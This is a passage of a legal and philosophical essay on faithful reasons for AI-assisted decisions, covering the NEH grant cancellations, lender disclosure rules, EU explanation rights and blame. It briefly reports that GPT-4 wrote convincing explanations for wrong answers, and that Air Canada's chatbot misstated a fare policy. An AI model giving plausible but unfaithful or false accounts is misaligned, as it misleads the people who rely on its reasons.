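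Ascher and Lewis argue that an official must do more than sign a reason to adopt it. The law requires agencies to consider the evidence and the public's comments. An official who approves a model's text unread has done neither, and also risks a finding that the reason was contrived. In their view, an agency that relies on a model must explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and how it checked the results, as it already must for mathematical models.

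*Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, an article in The Regulatory Review, reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the US air quality limit for ozone, confidently recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. To defend that number in court, officials would still have to review the health evidence and compare other limits, including the current one, according to a related post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Jones and Ünel think an agency is safer if a model gives the pros and cons of three options for staff to choose from than if the model proposes only one.

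Officials did adopt a model's reasons in a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of grants in the endowment's history.

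*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. DOGE then used these answers as its grounds for cancelling the grants.

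McMahon rejected the government's argument that the exchange with ChatGPT had merely provided context. She reasoned that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were the government's own. On 7 May 2026 she permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. CBS News reports that she found that the government had violated free speech and equal protection and had lacked authority under the statute.

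McMahon did not need to know whether ChatGPT's sentences described its computation. ChatGPT may have flagged the documentary for some other reason, but once DOGE adopted the sentence about Black civil rights, that sentence became the government's reason, and the reason was unlawful. A more careful official could have asked for a lawful-sounding reason to cancel each grant. Those reasons would have looked much better, and the saved prompts might have been the only sign that the decision came before the reasons. Anyone reviewing reasons that a model drafted should therefore ask for the prompts.

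Human review may not catch a bad draft. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses Nevada's plan to have a Google model draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would then sign or correct each draft. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Experts quoted in the press warned that a court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, so a factual mistake the referee overlooked might stand on appeal.

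Some laws require officials to think as well as to give reasons. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian minister relied on a summary of submissions about land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The judges held that his legal duty to "consider" the submissions meant applying his own mind to them. Good reasons from someone else, whether an assistant or a language model, would not meet such a duty. Pasquale wants courts to revive duties of this kind, though he notes it is hard to prove afterwards whether an official considered the arguments. Records of working time would at least show the clearest failures, such as a five-minute review of a three-hour hearing.

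### Explanations that lend too much authority

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask whether the explanations that AI systems give to the people they affect can do the work of legal reasons. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law:

1. *Better decisions.* Officials who have to write reasons slow down, and worry about what colleagues and appeal judges will think.
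2. *Due process.* People who know the reasons can challenge the decision.
3. *Human agency.* Giving reasons treats both the official and the person affected as capable of reasoning.
4. *Authority.* People accept decisions more readily when reasons come with them.

They conclude that machine explanations fail at the first three purposes. A prediction program does not slow down or fear embarrassment. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce clues that an expert must interpret, and the organisation running the system may prefer an explanation that discourages challenges. It is also unclear whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity.

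Machine explanations serve the fourth purpose too well. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-4 wrote reasonable, coherent explanations even for nonsensical or wrong answers. They also cite evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request if it comes with a justification, even an empty one.

This is a legal argument, not an experiment, and some parts are stronger than others. The first failure depends on a machine having replaced the official. A ranger who has to defend a model's draft before a judge still has a reason to be careful, even though he has skipped the writing that would have slowed him down. The second failure does not apply to a readable model, such as the law school formula in the previous section, because a rejected applicant can check the sum. The third is more of an open question, which the paper leaves for others to settle. The warning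 about authority is the most serious for agencies, because fluent prose may also sway a court that judges a rule as written.

### Asking for justifiability instead

In 2023 Babic and Cohen insisted on motivating reasons and recommended models simple enough to provide them. In their 2026 article with Savulescu, they still prefer simple models where these work, but accept that such models cannot yet replace the complex ones that process text, images or health records. For those complex models, they ask for *justifiability*, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how the system's decisions distribute benefits and harms. They think people, not software, should make that case. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews a trial judge's stated reasons even if it suspects that she favours prosecutors.

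The proposal's main example is a queue for kidney transplants. An algorithm ranks 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, above 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. It is hard to see what could justify this ranking, and anyone can object to it without looking inside the algorithm. The proposal works well here because the problem is visible in the results.

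The proposal by Babic and colleagues works less well when the results look acceptable. They imagine another transplant algorithm, which is fair and easy to understand except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use this example to show that people may not trust a system even when they understand it. But the example also counts against their proposal, because someone has to discover the rule about cars before anyone can object to it. Until then, a hospital could give every driver of a red sports car a plausible medical reason for their place in the queue.

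In a third example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say that this may be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's test misses illness in Black patients. Here too, the hospital has to find out what caused the gap before it can say whether its policy is justified.

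The census case is a harder test because the Supreme Court thought the evidence could justify a citizenship question. A review that looked only for an adequate justification might well have let the decision stand. The decision failed because the stated reason was contrived. Babic and colleagues accept a similar exception in the extreme case where there is evidence that a judge took a bribe. With that exception, justifiability can be the normal standard for officials' reasons, but not the only one.

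A reviewer who has only the ranger's letter can accept it as a justification once she has checked the permit rules and counted the walkers, but she should not treat it as evidence of his motive. To look for favouritism, she would need his messages from before the refusal and a list of the stalls he has allowed on equally busy trails. If a language model drafted the letter, she should also ask whether the ranger had already decided when he wrote the prompt. The park service could turn the reason into a rule, such as no stalls on trails with more than 200 walkers an hour. The next applicant could rely on that rule whatever the ranger's motive for refusing Omar, provided the service applied it to everyone.

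## Telling a refused applicant the reasons

A judge can review the refusal of Omar's coffee stall without knowing why the ranger refused it. Omar, like anyone refused a loan or a university place, mostly wants to know how to get a different answer.

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, calls this an interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to put one's case to the people who decide and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. People use this ability to ask an institution to correct a mistake or an unfair decision, and to take steps to qualify for something in the future. The second use depends on the first, because long-term plans make sense only for people who can expect to get mistakes corrected.

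Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters most in institutions that people can't easily avoid. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model that rated its teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who were fired could find nobody to explain why. So they couldn't show that a rating was wrong or learn what they should have done differently.

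Dana might use the bank's letter to correct an error, to change something, or to plan. If the letter gives her income as the reason when it was really her profession, she would look for errors in her income record, try to earn more, or plan to reapply once her income rises, and none of these would address the reason she was refused.

| What Dana wants to do | What she needs to know | What the false reason may lead her to do | What could replace a faithful reason |
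|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Which record counted against her | Check her income and never notice that the bank recorded the wrong profession | A copy of the data the bank used |
| Change something | A change that would have got her the loan | Take on a little extra work and get a second refusal | A run of the model with that change made |
| Plan ahead | Whether the bank will decide the same way next time | Put off buying the car until a better contract starts | A rule that the bank promises to follow |

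A reason that merely could be true is not much better. Babic and Cohen imagine someone waiting at a cinema for a friend, Dave. Dave's partner says he could be held up at work. That would explain why he is late, but so would a traffic jam or a sick relative. The person waiting needs to know which it is to decide whether to buy the tickets, book a later show or go in alone.

### What a rejected law student can do with a formula

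Babic and Cohen's imaginary law school, from earlier sections, shows what it takes to give usable advice. They made up college grades and LSAT scores for 150 students, labelled each student suitable or unsuitable, and fitted two models to the data, a straight-line formula and a small neural network.

| | Formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable students admitted | 8 | 4 |
| Suitable students rejected | 1 | 2 |
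| Total errors in 150 | 9 | 6 |

If the school uses the formula, it can publish the weights, and a rejected applicant can work out every combination of grades and test score that would have got her in this year. If her LSAT score is nearly perfect, she will see that a few more points would not have got her in, and can spend the year on extra courses instead. The cut-off may be different next year.

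The network sends the two numbers through more than a dozen intermediate units, so nobody can say simply how much each number counts. The school therefore fits a surrogate, the straight line from an earlier section. The line is accurate around an LSAT score of 165 but wrong at 175, where it implies that a 3.0 average is enough but the network requires 3.4.

Suppose the network rejects an applicant with a test score of 165 and a 3.2 average, and the school shows her the line. The line explains her rejection accurately. She has finished her degree and cannot easily change her grades, so she studies, retakes the test a year later and gets a 175. According to the line, her 3.2 is now more than enough, but the network rejects her again.

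Defenders of surrogates can reply that methods such as LIME fit a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen answer that an explanation that varies by applicant cannot describe the boundary the school applied to everyone. Such a line can still correctly predict the effect of small changes to her application, as noted in the first section, but she needs to know the effect of a large one.

The school could avoid the problem without replacing the network. Before she starts studying, it could enter a 175 and a 3.2, see that the network still rejects her, and try higher grades until the network accepts her at 3.4. Babic and Cohen don't object to letting applicants try out a model this way, but they think the benefits are limited. They also note that the boundary moves when the school updates the model with new data. Updating the formula moves its boundary too, but anyone can see what has changed.

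### Is a readable model worth three more mistakes?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Babic and Cohen quote her view that an explanation of an opaque model is a separate model that is "not faithful to what the original model computes". If the explanation matched the original everywhere, the school could use it instead.

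In the law school, following Rudin's advice would lower accuracy from 96% to 94%. Babic and Cohen would rather have institutions face such a choice openly than use explanations that seem to avoid it.

The figures illustrate the choice, but they don't show how much the two models' error rates usually differ, because Babic and Cohen invented the data. Even with real students, a difference of three errors in 150 could easily be due to chance. A school or lender that says it needs an opaque model should therefore compare it with a readable one on a large number of new cases.

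It should also count the two kinds of error separately. In the example, the network makes fewer mistakes in total but rejects twice as many suitable students. At the same rates, with 15,000 applicants, the network would make 300 fewer mistakes than the formula but turn away 100 more suitable students. The school benefits from the gain in accuracy because it admits fewer students who will struggle, while applicants get a worse explanation and a higher risk of wrongful rejection. With other data the result could be the reverse, and then a refused applicant might reasonably prefer the network.

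A readable model doesn't make every mistake visible. A rejected applicant can find a wrong grade or a slip in the calculation. But if the formula rejects a suitable student, she may find nothing wrong with the sum. The formula underestimated how well she would do, and nobody can know that when she applies. To challenge the prediction, she would have to offer evidence that the formula ignores.

Readability also depends on the reader. Babic and Cohen treat it as a matter of degree, with two-input formulas at one end and networks with millions of adjustable numbers at the other. Most applicants would not understand logistic regression, which some researchers call readable, because its terms add up in log-odds. Rudin's case is therefore strongest when a model that uses only a short list of numbers can make the decision nearly as well as any other. For loans, a lender can check this by testing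 both simple and complex models.

### What American lenders have to disclose

US law doesn't require lenders to use readable models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

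Several further rules limit what a lender can leave out or substitute:

- It must include every factor that was a principal reason, although listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.
- If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record which that person reviewed.
- If an application passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
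- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.
- It is not enough to mention that the lender used a credit report, or to repeat the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

These requirements call only for factor-level faithfulness, since the lender need not say how or why a factor counted. The lender also has some freedom in choosing which factors to call principal. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for a lender that awards points for each factor. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In both, the reasons given are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

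Suppose Ruth applies to a lender with a pass mark of 105.

| | Payment history | Credit use | Residence | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's points | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 85 |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | 27 | 18 | 26 | 106 |
| Ruth's shortfall | 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 118 |
| Ruth's shortfall | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 33 |

The first method lists residence first, then credit use, then payment history. The second reverses that order. Both lists are true, since one shows how Ruth differs from applicants who were narrowly approved and the other how she differs from a typical applicant. But the lender doesn't have to say in the letter which comparison it made, so it could pick the method that gives the less awkward reason. It can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one, which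 leaves it a lot of choice when the two approved methods give different results.

If the letter has room for only two reasons, the choice of method affects what Ruth does next. Under the first method, the letter lists "length of residence" and "credit use". Even if she scored as well on both as the people who barely passed, she would have 85 + 8 + 7 = 100 points, and the lender would refuse her again. Under the second, it lists "payment history" and "credit use". Reaching the average for all applicants on both would give her 85 + 12 + 10 = 107 points, enough for the loan.

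Neither list shows her the quickest way to pass. Suppose the lender gives 40 points for credit use to people who owe almost nothing on their cards. Ruth could pay off her cards this month, gain 20 points and reach exactly 105. She can only wait for her time at her address to grow, and repairing her payment history may take years. Both methods rank credit use second because they measure distance from an average, which doesn't depend on how easily she can change each factor.

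The methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender must first divide the score among them. That adds the problem of linked factors described in the first section.

### After the circulars

The CFPB once published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The first, from 2022, told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The second, from 2023, included the example behind Dana's letter and also discussed lenders that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason in such a case, and the lender would have to name something like the type of shop or the goods.

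The CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

The withdrawal took away a clear warning to lenders about how the rule applies to AI, but it removed no legal duties, because the circulars only explained how the agency read the law. The 2023 circular's most important point for Dana, that a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on the sample form, came from the official commentary on Regulation B. The regulation did change in 2026, but GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by the US Congress's audit office, lists no amendments on giving reasons, only ones on discrimination and related matters, which the next section covers.

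### Seeing the data

To correct an error, an applicant may need the bank's data more than its reasons. A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose when it relied on information from outside its own files and the application. Even so, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that someone refused after a check of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got that history.

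Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Banks there must then tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

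If Dana had a copy of the data, she could discover that the bank had recorded the wrong profession, even if its letter gave her income as the reason. In this respect, the data can make up for an unfaithful reason. But a model may use hundreds of inputs, many of them obscure, and small errors are common in long records. So she still needs a faithful list of the main factors to know which errors are worth disputing.

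### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

European law requires more than a list of factors. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment of CK, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company had told her only that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected anything more. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce that ruling but decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing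 new. CK went back to court.

By then there were clear signs that the information was wrong. The score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. Even a correct account of how equal weighting produced the good score would have been useless to her, because the refusal wasn't based on that score.

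To let CK check the explanation, an expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company give her the data it had used, the formula, her points for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same points. The company would also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. That list would make this a real test, because a company could easily invent a formula to fit one person's score but would struggle to make it fit everyone else's.

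The EU court required a faithful explanation, though it did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that the system's complexity did not excuse the company from giving one. If the actual result differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

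However, the company could not meet this duty by just giving her a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise enough for her to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. So an explanation of the system's behaviour may satisfy the court, even though the word "procedure" seems to call for an explanation of its mechanism. A US lender does not have to explain how it used an applicant's data, but the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says people should be able to understand both which of their data were used and how.

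The judgment leaves CK little power to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. Austria cannot have a blanket rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure. A court that receives the material could compare the explanation with other people's scores, as the expert wanted, but the judgment does not require it to.

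The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes on its own. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. People who suffer a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the current timetable.

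### Telling applicants what would have changed the result

The EU court's suggestion amounts to what researchers call a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Sandra Wachter and co-authors proposed such explanations in 2018 as a way to inform people without explaining how the model works internally. The lender could tell Ruth, "We would have approved you if you had owed less than $200 on your cards." The lender can check this by changing one entry and running the model again, so it doesn't need a readable model or a surrogate.

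A counterfactual can be true and still be bad advice. Ruth might have got the loan if she had lived at the same address for ten more years, but she can't act on that. Usually many different changes would have been enough, and the lender chooses which to mention. The lender could ask Ruth which changes she is considering and test whether they would alter the decision.

The lender should also test for the side effects a change would have in practice. If Ruth pays off her cards from her savings, and the model counts savings too, she may gain 20 points for the lower card balance and lose 10 for the lower savings. A test that changes only the card balance would predict approval at 105 points, but her real score would be 95.

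The advice may also be out of date by the time the applicant reapplies. Ruth may need six months to clear her debts, and by then the lender may have a new model or a higher pass mark. The lender can protect her by promising, "If you owe less than $200 by June, and nothing else in your application has got worse, we will approve this loan." As long as the lender keeps its word, she can rely on that promise whatever caused the first refusal. If a promise would be too risky, the lender should at least give the date of the test and say that the model may change.

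An applicant cannot learn from a promise or an accurate counterfactual whether the lender treated her fairly. Suppose the bank reruns its model and finds that Dana would have got the loan if she had earned $9,000 more a year. That is true, and she can act on it by finding another client. But a dental hygienist would have got the loan on Dana's present income, so the bank in effect requires $9,000 more from a freelance illustrator. Dana cannot learn this from the bank's statement about her income, however carefully the bank tests it.

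To find out, she would need a second counterfactual in which only her profession changes. She has no reason to ask for one if the bank mentions only income, and the bank has little reason to offer it. Vredenburgh's proposal would help by giving people a right to explanations of the rules and of what causes outcomes across the whole population, provided by experts free of charge. Such an expert could compare freelancers and employees with the same finances, and tell Dana that the income she needs depends on her job.

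## Assigning blame

Suppose the expert tells Dana that the bank expects freelancers to earn $9,000 a year more than employees with the same finances. She may then want to know who is at fault. That could mean who caused the harm, who has to pay for it, or who deserves blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect. Suppose this happens in a factory where an engineer has rewired the switch to injure a colleague. The man who flipped the switch helped cause the explosion but probably doesn't deserve blame, while the engineer does. The law may also make the factory's owner pay the injured, even if she was at home and knew nothing about the wiring.

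| Question | What decides it | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Whose actions made a difference to the outcome | No |
| Who must pay? | The legal rule for that kind of harm | Under some rules |
| Who deserves blame? | What people knew, could control and were trying to do | Yes |

### Judging the will behind an act

The philosopher Peter Strawson (1963) points out in *Freedom and Resentment* that it hurts just as much when someone treads on your hand by accident as when he does it out of contempt, but you resent the contempt far more. On this view, blame is a response to the *quality of will* behind an action, meaning the goodwill, indifference or malice the action reflects.

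Babic and Cohen apply this to a doctor who orders needless tests so he can bill for them. One test happens to reveal a rare tumour, which surgeons remove. The patient is better off, but Babic and Cohen think we can still blame the doctor. They contrast him with a doctor who removes a tumour because she has strong evidence that it is malignant. The tumour turns out to be benign, so the operation was unnecessary, but she deserves praise for acting on the evidence.

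If the first doctor wrote "precautionary screening" in the file, the patient would probably thank him. To judge him correctly, she needs an explanation that is faithful about which factors influenced his decision, including the payment for each test. His own account is poor evidence because he has a strong reason to hide the payment, and he may even have convinced himself that he was being careful. An investigator could compare the tests he ordered when paid per test with those he ordered for similar patients while on a fixed salary.

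Excuses are explanations too, and they work only if they are true. Strawson divides them into two groups. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" suggest that the injury did not come from ill will, but we can still hold the person responsible for other things. "He's only a child" suggests that we should not resent the person at all. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson later made both knowledge and the ability to do otherwise conditions of responsibility.

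### Can a model deserve blame?

Babic and Cohen think that people can properly blame an algorithm, although developers usually respond to a faulty model by retraining it, which looks like the objective attitude. They rely on Babic and Johnson King's *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, which argues that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for those groups. How the decision-maker weighs different kinds of error is part of the evidence of this relative concern.

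Suppose a lending model counts each default as a loss of 4 and each refusal of a good borrower as a loss of 1. It will refuse anyone whose chance of default, p, satisfies 4p > 1 − p, which means above 20%. Now suppose it counts the refusal of a good borrower from a certain minority as a loss of only 0.5. The limit for members of that minority falls to about 11%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default will get the loan unless she belongs to the minority. Wrongly refusing her then counts half as much as wrongly refusing someone outside it, and people resent that kind of unequal concern.

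*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that only an agent that can author and bear commitments is morally responsible, even though we can call a language model's output wrong or immoral. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions, and holds that responsibility also requires moral cognition. On this account, AI systems might eventually qualify. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that looking for the right capacity is a mistake, because people's own practices confer the standing to be held accountable.

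The lending example doesn't settle the dispute, because the minority applicant could resent the bank's staff instead of the model. Someone at the bank either chose the 0.5 or failed to notice that training had produced it. Blaming the model would also do little for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a model cannot pay compensation or lose a job.

Blaming people can be hard too. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system causes harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen. In a well-known example, a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that we can still blame the commander, since he could have left the weapon off and could foresee that it might make mistakes. But anyone who starts a car can foresee that it might hit someone, and we don't blame every driver who has an accident.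 Blame also depends on how likely the mistake was, what the commander did to prevent it, and whether he had a good reason to take the risk.

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations of how a model works draw attention away from the choices of the people who designed and deployed it. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visa revocations were reported in the first month and a half. A list of the phrases the tool weighs heavily might explain why it flagged a particular student, but it would not show who decided that such posts were grounds for revoking a visa, or how many mistaken revocations they would accept. Pamuk also objects that telling an applicant what she should have done differently makes her seem responsible for the refusal.

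Ordinary people do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people read about AI systems that had done something immoral. They judged the AI's conduct more harshly, but not that of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. People can also blame the wrong human. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest operator takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

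A surrogate model is a poor basis for blame. Babic and Cohen imagine a patient ranked low in the queue for a kidney. A second program, the surrogate, explains the ranking by citing age and gender, and campaigners denounce a "sexist algorithm". If the ranking model never used gender, their accusation is false. A surrogate that leaves out gender could also make a biased system look fair, which is just as serious an error. Before accusing or clearing anyone, the campaigners should ask for a test in which only the patient's gender changes.

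### Proving that a reason is a pretext

Courts have decades of experience with false reasons in discrimination cases. In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He protested by helping to block the roads to its plant, and when he later applied for a new job there, the company turned him down and cited the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

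1. The worker shows that he belongs to a racial minority and was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for similar people.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason.
3. The worker gets a chance to prove that the reason is a pretext.

The Court suggested that Green look for white employees who had done something comparable and kept their jobs. He later lost the case, but such comparisons remain a standard way to expose a pretext.

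An employer's false reason for firing someone does not prove discrimination by itself. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge found that a Missouri halfway house had given false reasons for firing a Black supervisor, but thought that personal dislike might have been the real reason. The Supreme Court held that judges and juries may infer discrimination from a false reason but don't have to.

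Suppose 30 of 100 employers in such cases discriminated, and 24 of those 30 gave a false reason. Of the other 70, 14 also gave a false reason, perhaps to hide a personal feud. Finding that an employer gave a false reason then raises the chance that it discriminated from 30% to 63% (24 of 38).

A lawyer's reason for rejecting a potential juror doesn't have to be a good one. US lawyers can strike a limited number of potential jurors without explanation, but not because of their race. If the other side gives grounds to suspect a racial motive, the lawyer must state a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor had struck two Black men from the jury in a robbery trial. He objected to one man's long, unkempt hair and said that both men's beards looked suspicious to him. The Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's view that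 the stated reason had to be plausible and relevant to serving on a jury, but added that judges would probably treat a far-fetched reason as a pretext.

A court would treat the park ranger who turned down Omar's coffee stall in almost the opposite way. Judges would ask only whether crowding justified the refusal, unless that reason looked as contrived as the one in the census case. A judge reviewing a jury strike asks whether the juror's hair actually motivated the prosecutor, even if it didn't justify the strike. A plausible but unfaithful reason is therefore good enough for the ranger, but not for the prosecutor if someone can show that it was not the real reason.

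Judges often judge a lawyer's sincerity by his manner, but the card-trick experiment showed that confidence proves little. Written records and comparisons are better evidence. In a 1987 murder trial in Georgia, prosecutors struck all four eligible Black jurors and gave a list of reasons for each. They said one was too young at 34, but accepted a white juror aged 21. The defence later obtained the prosecution's notes, in which the Black jurors' names were highlighted in green. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that at least two of the strikes were discriminatory.

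Comparisons can also expose people who believe their own false reasons. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in 1986 that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" when he wouldn't see a white juror that way. A federal appeals court held in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999) that employment law covers both conscious and unthinking bias. A manager who believes his own false reason can therefore make the employer as liable as one who lies, though we may blame him less.

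### Paying without a bad motive

Other legal rules hold someone liable whatever their motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men had one, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not shown that the diploma helped anyone do the work, and the Supreme Court ruled against it without finding that it meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination *disparate impact*. The company's explanation mattered only as a justification. Evidence that people with diplomas did the jobs better would have helped its defence, even if nobody had considered that when making the rule.

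Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies this to software, including AI systems. The injured person doesn't have to prove motive or carelessness but generally has to show that a defect caused the injury, so a false explanation of how the product failed can still defeat a claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and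 ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal didn't need to know why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer, because Moffatt had a screenshot of what it wrote and had relied on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Since this was not strict liability, a company with thorough testing records might have had a better defence.

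### When lenders are liable only for intent

For almost fifty years, US credit law also covered disparate impact. Regulation B, which requires lenders to give reasons, adopted the approach from *Griggs* as its "effects test". A lender could break the law unintentionally if its practice harmed a protected group more than others. Such a practice was allowed only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

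The CFPB removed this test in a rule published in April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The amended regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lenders still may not treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, or intentionally use a neutral factor as a proxy for one.

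The change matters to Dana if most of the freelancers who apply to her bank are women. Under the old rule, she could have shown that counting profession led the bank to refuse more women, and the bank would then have had to defend the practice, whatever its motive. Now she has to show that the bank chose or applied the factor in order to disadvantage women. Under either rule, the false letter hides which factor she should challenge. Under the new one, it may also be evidence of intent, because a lender that knowingly wrote "income" when it meant "profession" may have had something to hide.

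But Dana's letter came from a program that picks the closest entry on a checklist. Suppose that program names the wrong reason in half of all refusals, whether or not the lender meant to discriminate. If 30 of 100 lenders discriminated, 15 of them and 35 of the other 70 will have given a false reason. Of the 50 lenders that gave a false reason, 15 discriminated, which is the same 30% as among all lenders. A false reason from such a program is therefore useless as evidence of intent. A regulator that wants stated reasons to mean something should first require lenders to test the accuracy of those reasons.

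Dana would need other records to prove intent, such as messages about why the bank's developers added profession, results that showed them its effect on women, and documents describing any alternatives they rejected. Even proof that they knew about the effect might not be enough. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional case about a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for government jobs. Over 98% of the veterans were men, but the Supreme Court upheld the law because nobody had shown that legislators passed it "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women.

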